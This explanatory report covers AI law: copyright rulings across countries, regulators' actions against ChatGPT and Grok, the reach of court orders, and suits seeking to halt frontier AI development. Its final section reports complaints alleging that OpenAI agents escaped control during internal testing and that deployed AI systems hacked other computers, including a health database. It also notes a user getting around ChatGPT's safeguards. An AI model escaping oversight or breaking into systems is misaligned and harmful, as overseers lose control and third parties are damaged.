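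How well the safeguards work also matters in court. In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had been at risk long before he used it, and that he had broken its terms by getting around its protections. The family's lawyer replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in the way it was designed to work. Newer protections may strengthen this defence in later cases, but they also give OpenAI more promises to keep. If OpenAI tells parents that it will warn them and then doesn't, a state can cite the broken promise as deception without proving that ChatGPT caused a child's death.

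## What happens when courts in different places rule differently?

The best evidence on what happens when courts disagree about AI comes from copyright, because judges in several countries have already ruled on how companies train their models. Two federal judges in California held that training a model on books was fair use. A Munich court held that two of OpenAI's models contained unlawful copies of song lyrics, while an English judge held that an image generator contained no copies. The EU's Court of Justice has not yet ruled in its first case on generative AI. Its advocate general, who advises the judges, has given an opinion, but it doesn't bind them.

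The table compares six cases. ROSS was a legal-research start-up, and Stability AI makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. The other four defendants are frontier developers.

| Case | Conduct judged | Holding | Remedy | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic*, San Francisco, June 2025 | Training on books; scanning bought books; keeping over seven million pirated ones | Training and scanning were fair use; keeping a pirated library was not | $1.5 billion settlement | Closed without an appeal ruling on fair use |
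| *Kadrey v. Meta*, San Francisco, June 2025 | Training on pirated books | Fair use, because 13 authors had not proved harm to their market | None | Other issues await trial; too early to appeal |
| *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, Third Circuit, September 2026 | Training a search tool on a rival's legal notes | Not fair use | Liable for copying 2,243 notes; no sum set | This is the appeal ruling; the case continues below |
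| *GEMA v. OpenAI*, Munich, November 2025 | Storing nine song lyrics in models and reproducing them in answers | Both infringed copyright | Ban on reproducing the lyrics, damages, disclosure of use and revenue | Under appeal |
| *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, London, November 2025 | Supplying in Britain a model trained elsewhere | The model was not an "infringing copy"; a narrow trademark breach over watermarks | None for copyright | Getty received permission to appeal |
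| *Like Company v. Google*, EU Court of Justice, opinion of November 2026 | Gemini's alleged use of Hungarian news articles in training and answers | Adviser's view: training is generally allowed, but answers can infringe | None yet; a Hungarian court will decide the claim | Judgment pending |

### Which disagreements are real?

The facts on which ROSS lost hardly resemble those of a chatbot case. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos, using short notes on points of law that Thomson Reuters editors had written for the company's Westlaw database. The finished tool found passages in court judgments and generated no text. ROSS advertised it as a rival to Westlaw, and some law firms switched. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), Judge Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case".

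The Third Circuit's decision in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* was the first American appeals ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*, so both sides want to draw broader conclusions from it. A rights holders' group published Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026). Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the judges got the law wrong and harmed fair use. The ruling doesn't bind the courts in California and New York that are hearing the main copyright suits against frontier developers.

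The two California judges disagreed about the law itself. A judge deciding fair use weighs the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much was copied and the effect on the original's market. William Alsup, in the Anthropic case, and Vince Chhabria, in the Meta case, applied this test to similar conduct two days apart. Alsup treated the pirated library as a separate use that later training could not justify. Chhabria judged Meta's downloads by their eventual purpose, which was training, so the piracy did not defeat Meta's defence.

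Alsup and Chhabria also disagreed about competition from machine-written books. Alsup compared the authors' worry to a complaint that schools teach children to write well. Chhabria thought a flood of such books would often defeat a fair-use defence, and Meta won mainly because the authors had offered almost no evidence of such a flood. Authors who bring that evidence could win under Chhabria's reasoning and lose under Alsup's.

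The Munich and London rulings conflict partly because the courts had different evidence. GEMA showed the Munich judges that a simple request, such as asking for the chorus of a song, produced its members' lyrics. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports that this persuaded them the model had memorised the songs, even though they did not know exactly what was in the training data. In London, Getty had dropped its claims about training and about the images the model produced. It was left arguing that the model itself was an illegal copy, although it had not shown that the model stored any photograph. The courts may still differ in principle. The Munich judges thought it irrelevant that a model holds probabilities instead of text if someone can get the text back out, but no English judge has yet ruled on a model that reproduces a work on request.

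Europe's clearest disagreement is over Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which lets companies copy works for "text and data mining" (the automated analysis of text and data) unless the owner has opted out. The Munich court held that Article 4 covers assembling a training set but not the training that follows, when the model memorises works. In *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, the Court of Justice's adviser, Szpunar (2026), agrees that training involves copying but thinks Article 4 generally allows it. Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026) argue in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, a paper funded by Google, that training is not copying at all.

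GEMA might win even on Szpunar's view. He would limit the exception to works that the developer obtained lawfully and whose owners had not opted out, as KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) explains. GEMA had opted out, and its members had not consented to the lyrics being on the internet. That would leave only the question of whether GEMA had opted out in a machine-readable form, as the directive requires for online material.

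In July 2026 the same Munich chamber applied American law in GEMA's case against the music generator Suno, and held that Suno's training in the United States was not fair use. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Münchner Gericht schützt Musiker gegen KI-Nutzung* gives two of the judges' reasons, that Suno had got around protections against downloading and that its purpose was commercial. The first is close to Alsup's objection to piracy, so the conflict with California is smaller than it might seem. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* describes the decision as the first European ruling that training done entirely outside the EU can create liability in Germany. The ruling was not final, and Suno said it might appeal.

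### What did developers change?

Anthropic agreed to pay about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books and to destroy the pirated files it had downloaded from two online libraries. It did not have to withdraw any model, and it received no licence for future training. The authors gave up only claims over past conduct and can still sue over its models' output.

The main change in how Anthropic gets books began before the company was sued. According to Alsup's ruling, the company had grown wary of pirated books for legal reasons. In early 2024 it hired a former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, and it then bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. The authors did not sue until August 2024, so fear of a lawsuit explains the change better than the lawsuit or the settlement does. Alsup's ruling mostly confirmed that the new method was legal.

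Licensing also began before any of these rulings. OpenAI signed a deal with the Associated Press in July 2023, five months before the *New York Times* sued it, and later made agreements with Axel Springer, the *Financial Times* and News Corp, the last reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. Microsoft reportedly paid HarperCollins $5,000 a book, more than Anthropic paid for each pirated book. In 2025 Amazon licensed the *New York Times*, and Meta made deals with several news publishers. Most of these deals were made in the United States, where developers had the best chance of winning in court.

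Litigation doesn't explain all of developers' spending on licences. A developer might pay for a licence to avoid being sued, but it also gets things that fair use can't give it, such as paywalled articles and a steady supply of current news. Many news deals cover showing articles in a chatbot's answers as well as training. The effect of litigation is clearer in music, where Suno agreed to replace its models with licensed ones when it settled with Warner Music in November 2025.

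Developers have also made it easier to opt out. In 2023 OpenAI and Google began letting websites refuse AI training through robots.txt, a file that specifies which pages automated crawlers may collect. KIberblick reported in November 2026 that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intended to respect a shared opt-out signal. These opt-outs work worldwide, although the right behind them exists in the EU but not in the United States.

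An opt-out from training doesn't stop a chatbot from looking up an article to answer a question. Google uses the same crawler for these lookups and for its search engine, so a publisher that blocks it may lose readers. Szpunar acknowledges this problem but concludes that publishers are in a strong bargaining position. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, reasonably objects that a chatbot can use another publisher's article, while a publisher can't easily replace Google.

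### Do developers follow the strictest court?

One prediction is that a company that runs one model worldwide will obey the strictest court everywhere, because running several versions costs more. The worldwide opt-outs fit this prediction, but they follow a European statute and cost developers little. The response to the Munich rulings does not fit it. OpenAI appealed, and at the end of July 2026 GEMA was still trying to get AI companies to buy licences.

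The Munich order also gave OpenAI little reason to change its practices worldwide. It concerned nine songs, and its ban on storing them applied to computers in Germany, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. The maximum fine was €250,000 for each violation. In the United States, a court can award between $750 and $150,000 for each work, with the highest awards reserved for deliberate infringement. For the books in the Anthropic settlement, the possible total ranged from about $360 million to $72 billion. Alsup's ruling was better for developers than Munich's because he approved of training itself, yet it led to a far larger payment. The amount at stake seems to matter more to a developer than how strict the court is.

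The rival prediction is that developers will treat disagreement between courts as permission to wait. They have mostly done so on whether training needs a licence. They kept training and releasing models while the cases went on, and none of the six courts ordered a frontier developer to stop.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, since a developer would also keep going if every court ruled in its favor. A better test is to compare questions on which courts disagree with those on which they mostly agree. Judges have been fairly consistent about how companies get their data. Alsup condemned the pirated library, the Munich judges objected to Suno bypassing download protections, and Szpunar would exclude pirate sites from the mining exception. Chhabria is the main judge to disagree. Anthropic now buys books, so conduct has changed most on the question where the law is clearest.

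But the company changed its practice before any of those decisions, when it was only guessing how courts would rule. Cost is another possible explanation. A second-hand book costs a few dollars, while a licence for everything in a training set could cost billions, so developers may have changed how they get books because that was the cheaper concession. The second prediction fits the record better than the first, but six cases are too few to separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of price.

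### How does a disagreement end?

The table gives one example of each way to settle a disagreement. The dates for the EU case come from Stephenson Harwood's *CJEU to rule on AI and copyright in a landmark case* and the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026).

| Route | Example | Time taken | Who has to follow the result |
|---|---|---|---|
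| Appeal | *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* | Over six years from the suit to the first appeal ruling | Federal courts in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands |
| Referral to the EU court | *Like Company v. Google* | 19 months from referral to opinion; judgment still to come | Courts throughout the EU |
| Legislation | The EU's 2019 copyright directive | Two years and seven months to adopt; two more for national laws | Everyone the law covers |
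| Settlement | *Bartz v. Anthropic* | About a year to agree; almost two to final approval | Anthropic and the authors and publishers who took part |

There will be no national answer until other American appeal courts rule, unless the Supreme Court steps in early. It usually waits until appeal courts disagree. Even if California's appeal court allows training a chatbot on books, it could treat ROSS as a different case because it involved a search tool, which would leave no direct conflict for the Supreme Court to resolve.

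In Europe, GEMA and OpenAI both suggested that the Munich judges ask the Court of Justice what Article 4 means. The judges refused because they thought the answer was obvious, but Szpunar's opinion suggests that it was not. A judgment in the Google case could lead courts in every EU country to apply the same rule, and was expected in 2027 according to Mondaq's *First ever CJEU case on generative AI and copyright* (2025).

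But that judgment may not address training. Szpunar advised the court to decline the questions about training, since nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on the Hungarian publisher's articles. He gave his view of training only for completeness and called some of it provisional. If the judges take his advice, the appeal court in Munich could refer the same questions again, and on the current timetable an answer would take roughly two more years.

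Legislation can resolve the question for a whole territory, but it dates quickly. The EU adopted its text-and-data-mining rules in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT, and judges now have to decide whether those rules apply to a technology that most legislators had not considered. A settlement is faster but leaves the legal disagreement unresolved. Anthropic's settlement with authors ended a case that could have given the federal appeals court that covers California an early chance to rule on AI training.

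No settlement yet covers copyright claims against a frontier developer in several countries. To negotiate one, the developer would need someone in each country who could sign for the rights holders there. Collecting societies such as GEMA can do that for many songwriters, but no single body represents the world's authors and news publishers.

### Is disagreement useful?

The California rulings support the argument that courts can usefully test different ideas while a question is open. Chhabria told authors what evidence they had failed to bring, and Alsup gave later judges a serious argument on the other side. Haste also has risks. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, written by a group of legal scholars, warns that a rash decision could leave Europe renting AI from foreign multinationals without solving the problem of creators' consent or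 pay.

Comparing places where courts disagree is also a poor way to learn whether a strict rule helps authors or holds back AI. The comparison only works if developers behave differently in each place, but they train much the same model for everyone. The effects of a German rule therefore spread beyond Germany and are hard to measure there. Judges have little economic evidence to learn from either. Schrepel counted 34 points in Szpunar's opinion that contain claims about the market, and 18 of them cite no source.

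Companies complain that in the meantime they have no rule to follow. In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief funded by Meta, Biga (2026) argues that an opt-out system works only if everyone can tell when an opt-out is valid. The complaint is fair on that point, because Szpunar accepts robots.txt as a valid opt-out but would also accept a sentence in a website's terms of use if current crawlers can reliably understand it. A developer can't easily predict whether a judge will think crawlers can understand a given sentence.

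The complaint is less convincing as an excuse for doing nothing. A developer could greatly reduce its risk in every court in the table by buying or licensing its books, respecting opt-outs, not bypassing paywalls and stopping its chatbot from reproducing long passages. Munich's rule is the hardest to plan for, because a developer may not know which of the millions of works in its training data the model has memorised until someone prompts the model for them.

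## Can a developer avoid an order by moving, splitting or withholding its product?

A developer that loses a case in one country can change its product everywhere, change it only in that country, leave the market, or disobey. The choice depends mainly on how much each option would harm the developer. It can also try to move its training or its legal base to another jurisdiction. That has worked at least once against a regulator, but it is much harder against a court in a place where the developer has customers and money.

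### What each option costs

Suppose a court orders a developer to stop its chatbot from doing something for users in one country. The table gives invented costs, in millions of dollars, first for a change that is easy to confine to that country and then for one that is hard to confine.

| Option | Easy to confine | Hard to confine |
|---|---|---|
| Change the product for everyone | 300 | 300 |
| Keep a separate local version | 160 | 400 |
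| Leave the market | 500 | 500 |
| Disobey | 550 | 550 |

The figure for disobeying assumes an even chance of paying 1,000 in penalties, plus 50 in legal costs. In the first column, the developer keeps a separate version, so users elsewhere notice no change. In the second, it changes the product for everyone, although the court asked for much less.

With these figures, a small market has little influence over the developer. If leaving cost only 100, the developer would leave in both cases. Weak penalties are also a problem. If the judge capped them at 100, disobeying would cost 100 (an expected 50 in penalties and 50 in legal costs), which is less than any change to the product would cost.

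A second order can change the developer's choice. If another court requires a different local version that costs another 160, the two versions cost 320 in total, and the developer is better off changing the product for everyone. But if both courts require the same restrictions, one restricted version can serve both countries at little extra cost. Identical orders in several countries may therefore make splitting the product more attractive, at least until too few users have the unrestricted version to make it worth keeping.

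The law professor Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way companies often follow EU rules outside the EU too. She gives five conditions. The market must be large, which makes leaving expensive. Its regulators must be able to enforce their rules, which makes disobeying expensive. The rules must be strict enough that a product that meets them is also legal elsewhere. They must apply to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers. The company must also find it hard to make different versions for different places, as in the table's second column. According to *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, Bradford finds the effect in fields that include environmental standards, data protection and online hate speech.

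Researchers disagree about how far the Brussels effect extends to AI. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) examined the EU's AI rules before they became law and thought parts of them were likely to have this effect, especially among large American companies with systems that the EU classes as high-risk. According to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a company that has already built a compliant product for Europe will sometimes earn more by selling it everywhere than by maintaining two versions. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* predicted a more limited effect.

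Court orders meet Bradford's conditions less often than EU regulations do. An EU regulation binds every company that sells in a market of some 450 million people, while a court order usually binds one company, often in a single country or state, and a higher court may overturn it.

### Which changes can stay in one place

A developer can easily confine filters, age checks and individual features to one place. They operate each time someone uses the chatbot, and an internet address or payment card usually shows roughly where that person is. Switching something off for users in one place is called geoblocking. Users can get round it with a virtual private network (VPN), which disguises their location, but most won't.

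Fine-tuning, the extra training that shapes how a model responds, is harder to confine to one jurisdiction. A developer can fine-tune a second version for a small fraction of the cost of the original model, but must then test and update both.

Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, can't sensibly vary by country. A developer can't change a setting to give German users a model that wasn't trained on a particular book. To remove the book's influence reliably, it would have to train the model again, which it would hardly do for one country. It can, however, choose by country whose data to collect. In 2024 X, Elon Musk's social network, told Ireland's High Court that it would stop using its European users' public posts to train the chatbot Grok, but users everywhere still get the resulting models.

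Internal research has no local version, because it has no users. If a court in San Francisco stopped OpenAI from training a model there, customers in every country would go without it.

The Munich order over song lyrics includes both kinds of demand. A filter for German users might stop ChatGPT from reproducing the lyrics, but it would not remove them from the models. The ban on storing the lyrics covers only computers in Germany, so OpenAI could probably comply with it by running the models elsewhere.

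### Italy's block on ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT there. It restored the service on 28 April, after making several changes.

Users in Italy had to confirm that they were over 18, or at least 13 with a parent's consent. OpenAI gave people throughout Europe a form for objecting to the use of their data in training, and published a fuller explanation of what it collected. Three days before ChatGPT's return, it had given users worldwide a setting that kept their conversations out of training. The Garante's pressure may have hastened that setting, but business customers also wanted more privacy. OpenAI did not retrain its models, although the Garante doubted that the training had a proper legal basis.

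Regulators in other European countries were starting to ask the same questions as Italy's, so OpenAI was protecting its access to all of Europe. The Italian market alone can't explain the effort, since OpenAI later said that its revenue there over the relevant period was about a twentieth of the €15 million it was eventually fined. In the table's terms, the cost of leaving was low for Italy alone, but would not have stayed low if the dispute had spread to France and Germany.

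*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) tracked the coding output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days after the block and then recovered. Searches for ways around the block rose at the same time, so some programmers had probably regained access to ChatGPT.

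The Garante announced its fine in December 2024. Its main findings, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*, were that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and had not been open with users about it. By then OpenAI had an Irish subsidiary. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, the authority in the country where a company has its main European base leads cross-border cases. The Garante had sent questions about OpenAI's continuing conduct to the Irish authority but believed it could still punish the company's earlier conduct.

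A Rome court suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The court decided that Italy had no power to judge OpenAI; it did not clear the company of the violations, as PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* emphasises. It also cancelled an order for OpenAI to run a public information campaign about AI training, the law firm WSGR reported in *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026).

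OpenAI had no European base when the Garante first acted, and it escaped the fine because it set one up in Dublin before the Garante had finished. OpenAI may not have planned this, since companies have good commercial reasons to open an office there, but a regulator can still lose a case because it took twenty months over it. The emergency block, which the Garante imposed within days of a data breach at OpenAI, changed more than the fine did.

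### The Grok images

In late December 2025, users of X became able to edit photographs with Grok, made by xAI, as SpaceX's AI division was then called. Many used it to make people in photographs appear undressed. The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) cites one nonprofit's estimate that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to depict children.

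Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily banned Grok, and other countries opened investigations. On 9 January xAI restricted the feature to paying users. Five days later, before any court had ruled, X announced two further limits, DW reported. The Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing for any user worldwide. X would also geoblock the creation of images of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only where such images were illegal. xAI's lawyers later said that strict safeguards had applied globally since at least 20 January.

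The Dutch court found that those safeguards didn't work well enough. Offlimits, a foundation that fights online abuse, applied for an emergency order on 19 February. On 9 March, days after the companies' lawyers had "categorically" denied that Grok could produce such material, Offlimits used it to make a video of a real man undressing. The judge granted the order on 26 March, five weeks after the application.

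OpenAI's Irish subsidiary had protected it from the Italian regulator, but X's Irish company gave no such protection in the Amsterdam District Court. The GDPR also lets people sue a company in the country where they live. Golunova (2026), in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*, explains that the court took jurisdiction over xAI because the company controlled the processing of Dutch residents' data.

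The order forbids xAI to generate images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their consent. Offlimits (2026) argues that this amounts to a worldwide ban, because Grok doesn't check where victims live. That overstates the order's legal scope. The judge declined, for example, to rule on X's distribution of fictional child images outside the Netherlands. But Offlimits has a good point in practice, because geoblocking depends on where the user is. A user in Texas can upload a photograph of someone in Utrecht, and xAI has no easy way of recognising who lives in the Netherlands. If the judge had protected users in the Netherlands instead of victims there, xAI could have complied quite easily by keeping a separate local version.

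The penalty was weaker, at €100,000 a day for each of the three companies sued, up to a limit of €10 million each, which a company that ignored the order would reach after 100 days. By comparison, SpaceX has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses in litigation over Grok and other matters, according to a court filing by the Minnesota Attorney General's Office. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that explicit images were still on Grok's platform. The report doesn't settle whether xAI had complied, because old images can stay online without Grok making new ones.

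Minnesota is the clearest example of splitting, although xAI was responding to a statute, not a court order. From 1 August 2026, the state banned tools that create realistic nude images of identifiable people, with penalties of $500,000 for each use. xAI sued to block the law and said in its court filing, quoted in Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), that it had "no practical choice" but to restrict image editing. It then disabled the capability only for users in Minnesota. eWeek's *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* reports that moderation of image-editing prompts from the state rose by more than 10%.

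That increase might suggest that the worldwide safeguards of January were looser than xAI had claimed, though some of the additional requests refused may have been harmless, because Minnesota's law also covers edits that the person pictured agreed to. In September, a federal judge refused to suspend the law, as MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reported. An appeals court put it on hold four weeks later, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The law then no longer prevented xAI from restoring the feature, which a company can do in a local version within hours.

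Several plaintiffs want broader changes. Jess Asato, a British MP, has asked the High Court in London to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). Virginia and Oregon sued in November under their consumer-protection laws. Virginia alleges that X misled the public about its January fix because users could still make the images through Grok's separate app and website (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*).

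The European Commission has been slower than the Dutch court. It opened its investigation in January and had not finished it by early December, when a separate EU ban on nudification tools took effect. Vergnolle (2026) found in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that X had never mentioned Grok in the three annual risk reports that EU law requires. The Commission is also under American pressure. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the US Justice Department is backing X's challenge to an earlier €120 million fine over other matters.

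### Keeping products out of Europe

Developers have often held products back from Europe, usually because of regulation rather than a lost case. Google released its chatbot Bard in 180 countries in May 2023 but kept it out of the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator had asked for more information. OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in December 2024 and brought it to the EU about eleven weeks later. Meta launched its AI assistant in the United States in September 2023 and in EU countries in March 2025, with fewer features there.

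These delays cost the companies some revenue but didn't force them to redesign anything for the rest of the world. All three products eventually arrived, as we would expect from the table for a market as large as Europe. A threat to withhold a product is therefore more credible for a few months than permanently, and more credible in a small country than in the EU.

European users suffer much of the harm from a delay, and may blame the regulator or judge instead of the developer. That gives a company a reason to publicize a withdrawal even when it expects to return.

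### Moving the training or the company

A developer can train its models in a country with more permissive copyright law, such as Japan, which has allowed most copying for data analysis since 2019. Copyright is territorial, so training abroad can defeat a claim. Getty dropped its English training claim against Stability AI because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain. But the Munich judges who ruled against the music generator Suno were willing to apply American law to American training. The EU's AI Act requires developers that sell general-purpose models in Europe to adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law. According to the act's preamble, this requirement applies wherever the training took place, though a preamble isn't binding on its own.

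A developer can move its data centres and change which company signs its contracts more easily than it can move people. For example, it can serve users in Germany from computers in Finland and contract with them through a company in Dublin. This may defeat a narrow order or change which regulator is in charge, but consumers can still sue in their own country.

An order from a developer's home court is the hardest kind to avoid. Leaving California or Delaware would be far harder for an American developer than moving from The Hague to London was for Shell. OpenAI could reincorporate in another state fairly cheaply, but a California court would keep its power over the company as long as its headquarters and researchers stayed in San Francisco. Moving those as well would mean persuading thousands of employees to go, and existing lawsuits would continue anyway. Moving abroad might also subject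 the company to American export controls on advanced chips.

### How far an order travels

A court can give a company under its jurisdiction orders that apply in other countries. For example, in 2011 Equustek, a Canadian maker of network equipment, sued a distributor that was passing off its own products as Equustek's. The distributor kept selling online, so Equustek obtained an order requiring Google to remove the distributor's websites from search results worldwide. Canada's Supreme Court upheld the order on 28 June 2017, as Loeb & Loeb's *Google LLC v. Equustek Solutions Inc* (2017) recounts.

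Google then sued in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Judge Edward Davila's *Order Granting Plaintiff’s Motion for Preliminary Injunctive Relief* (2017) held that Section 230, the American liability shield for online services, made the Canadian order unenforceable in the United States. Equustek did not contest the case. *California Court Holds That Orders Demanding Global De-Indexing Threaten Free Speech*, by the law firm Fenwick, described the ruling as an early blow to a trend towards global injunctions.

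The American ruling weakened the Canadian order less than it seemed to. EFF's *US Federal Court Rejects Global Search Order* (2017) pointed out that Google could ask the Canadian court to change its order. Google did so and lost in 2018, because the judge in British Columbia found that obeying the order would not make Google break American law. The American ruling protected Google from enforcement in the United States, but the worldwide order still bound the company in Canada, where it had offices and revenue. A frontier developer might get less protection at home than Google did, because Section 230 is a weaker defence for chatbots and the developer would have to rely more on free speech arguments.

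The EU's Court of Justice considered worldwide orders twice in 2019. In *Google v. CNIL*, the French data protection authority wanted Google to remove certain links about people from every version of its search engine. The court held that EU law required Google to remove the links only from its European versions and to at least seriously discourage Europeans from finding them through other versions. National authorities remained free to order removal from every version in a suitable case. Nine days later, in *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook*, the court held that EU law did not prevent an Austrian court from ordering Facebook to remove insults to a politician worldwide, as long as the order respected international law. European judges may therefore make worldwide orders but don't have to, and they can easily justify a narrower order when a search engine already geoblocks.

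A company with money in the country can't ignore such an order for long. If the company has no money there, the plaintiff has to ask a court elsewhere to enforce the judgment. Within the EU, enforcement is close to automatic. An Irish court, for example, would have to enforce the Dutch penalties against X's Irish company once the Dutch courts had fixed the final amount. In the United States, enforcement depends mostly on state law. Many states will enforce a foreign award of damages if the proceedings were fair, but their statutes generally exclude fines and penalties and don't cover orders to change a product.

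The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 was meant to make judgments easier to enforce abroad, and it now applies between the EU, the United Kingdom and a few other countries. The United States signed it in 2022 but has not ratified it. Even if it did, the convention would help few of the plaintiffs in AI cases. It excludes privacy, defamation and intellectual property, and it doesn't cover temporary orders. For claims over death or physical injury, its main route requires that the act that directly caused the harm took place in the country that gave the judgment. A developer would argue that the relevant act was designing the chatbot, which it did in San Francisco.

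### Models that no court can recall

An order against a developer doesn't reach copies of a model whose weights the developer has already published, and anyone running a copy can remove its safeguards.

In January 2025 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, tried to block DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, as it had blocked ChatGPT. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Its app disappeared from Italian app stores, but the weights of its models stayed on public websites. OpenAI had changed its service within a month of a similar order because it wanted European customers. A company that gives its model away and has no assets in Europe has much less reason to cooperate.

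How much this weakens a court order depends on who uses the product. A 14-year-old who talks to ChatGPT on a phone is unlikely to set up a model at home, but might switch to a small companion app built on open weights. People who want to make sexual images of a classmate have more reason to look for an alternative, and criminals planning a cyberattack have the most. An order that restricts one developer's chatbot will therefore protect ordinary users from the product more than it protects the public from determined attackers.

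## Can a court slow or stop the development of new models?

No court has yet ordered a frontier developer to stop building models, and a complete halt looks unlikely. A judge might well order something narrower, such as outside checks on how a company contains its models during training. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, but security failures explain both pauses better than any lawsuit.

### What Florida and the nonprofits want

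On 28 September 2026 Florida asked for a temporary injunction against OpenAI in Highlands County, where its case had returned from federal court. The state's most ambitious request is to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that the order would also cover Sam Altman, so he could personally face penalties for disobeying it.

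Florida's other requests concern the existing ChatGPT. The state wants OpenAI to keep minors in Florida off the chatbot, stop collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent, and stop misrepresenting the chatbot's safety. It also objects to ChatGPT's use of first-person language and to the way it prolongs conversations (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026). Florida argues in its motion that OpenAI has already endorsed outside limits and has "asked the government to tie them to the mast". OpenAI replied that it wants policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company" (Walker and Lotz, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, 2026). The court had not ruled by mid-November.

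The four nonprofits suing in San Francisco ask the court to bar five developers from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into such systems, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). The halt would last until the companies could address the risks, according to Slashdot's *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models* (2026). The five practices in the table, which the complaint calls unlawful, come from Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), and the evidence comes from the complaint's opening pages.

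| Practice | Evidence in the complaint | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones | Developers' statements that it is close | No statute forbids it |
| Developing human-level or superhuman AI | A Google DeepMind paper that calls human-level AI plausible by 2030 | No statute forbids it, and experts disagree about what counts |
| Deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks | Executives' warnings; Anthropic's statement to investors that insurers may be unable to cover the harm | The catastrophe has not happened |
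| Deploying systems that hack other people's computers | Attacks on an online platform and an Australian health database, among others | Computer-crime laws usually require knowledge or intent |
| Deploying systems that can escape control | The escape of hundreds of OpenAI agents in July | The agents escaped during internal testing, not from a product on sale |

As of 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no judge had ruled.

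### Do the claims have a legal basis?

To sue under California's unfair-competition statute, the nonprofits must persuade the court that diverting resources from other work counts as losing money or property. Their best support is *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), in which a doctors' group had spent staff time helping its members deal with an insurer's policy. The California Supreme Court accepted this as a loss because the group was pursuing its existing mission and not simply preparing to sue.

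The developers will probably say that a group like the Alliance for Secure AI exists to work on AI risk and would have spent the money on it anyway. That argument is weaker against Public Citizen, which also works on health care, trade and money in politics and could plausibly have used the time elsewhere. The case can go ahead if any one of the four has standing.

The nonprofits would have more trouble showing that they have standing to sue in federal court. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a group can't sue merely because it chose to spend money opposing something. But moving the case to federal court wouldn't end it, because a federal judge who found no standing would normally have to send it back to state court.

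The nonprofits also need a law that the developers are breaking. California's statute bans "unlawful" business practices, which lets plaintiffs base a claim on violations of other laws. For hacking, they can cite the state's computer-crime statute, but it applies to people who act knowingly. According to the complaint, OpenAI discovered the July attack only days later. The delay is good evidence of poor control, but weak evidence that OpenAI meant to hack anyone. Each further incident makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that it didn't act knowingly, because by then it knows that the agents it keeps running break into other people's systems.

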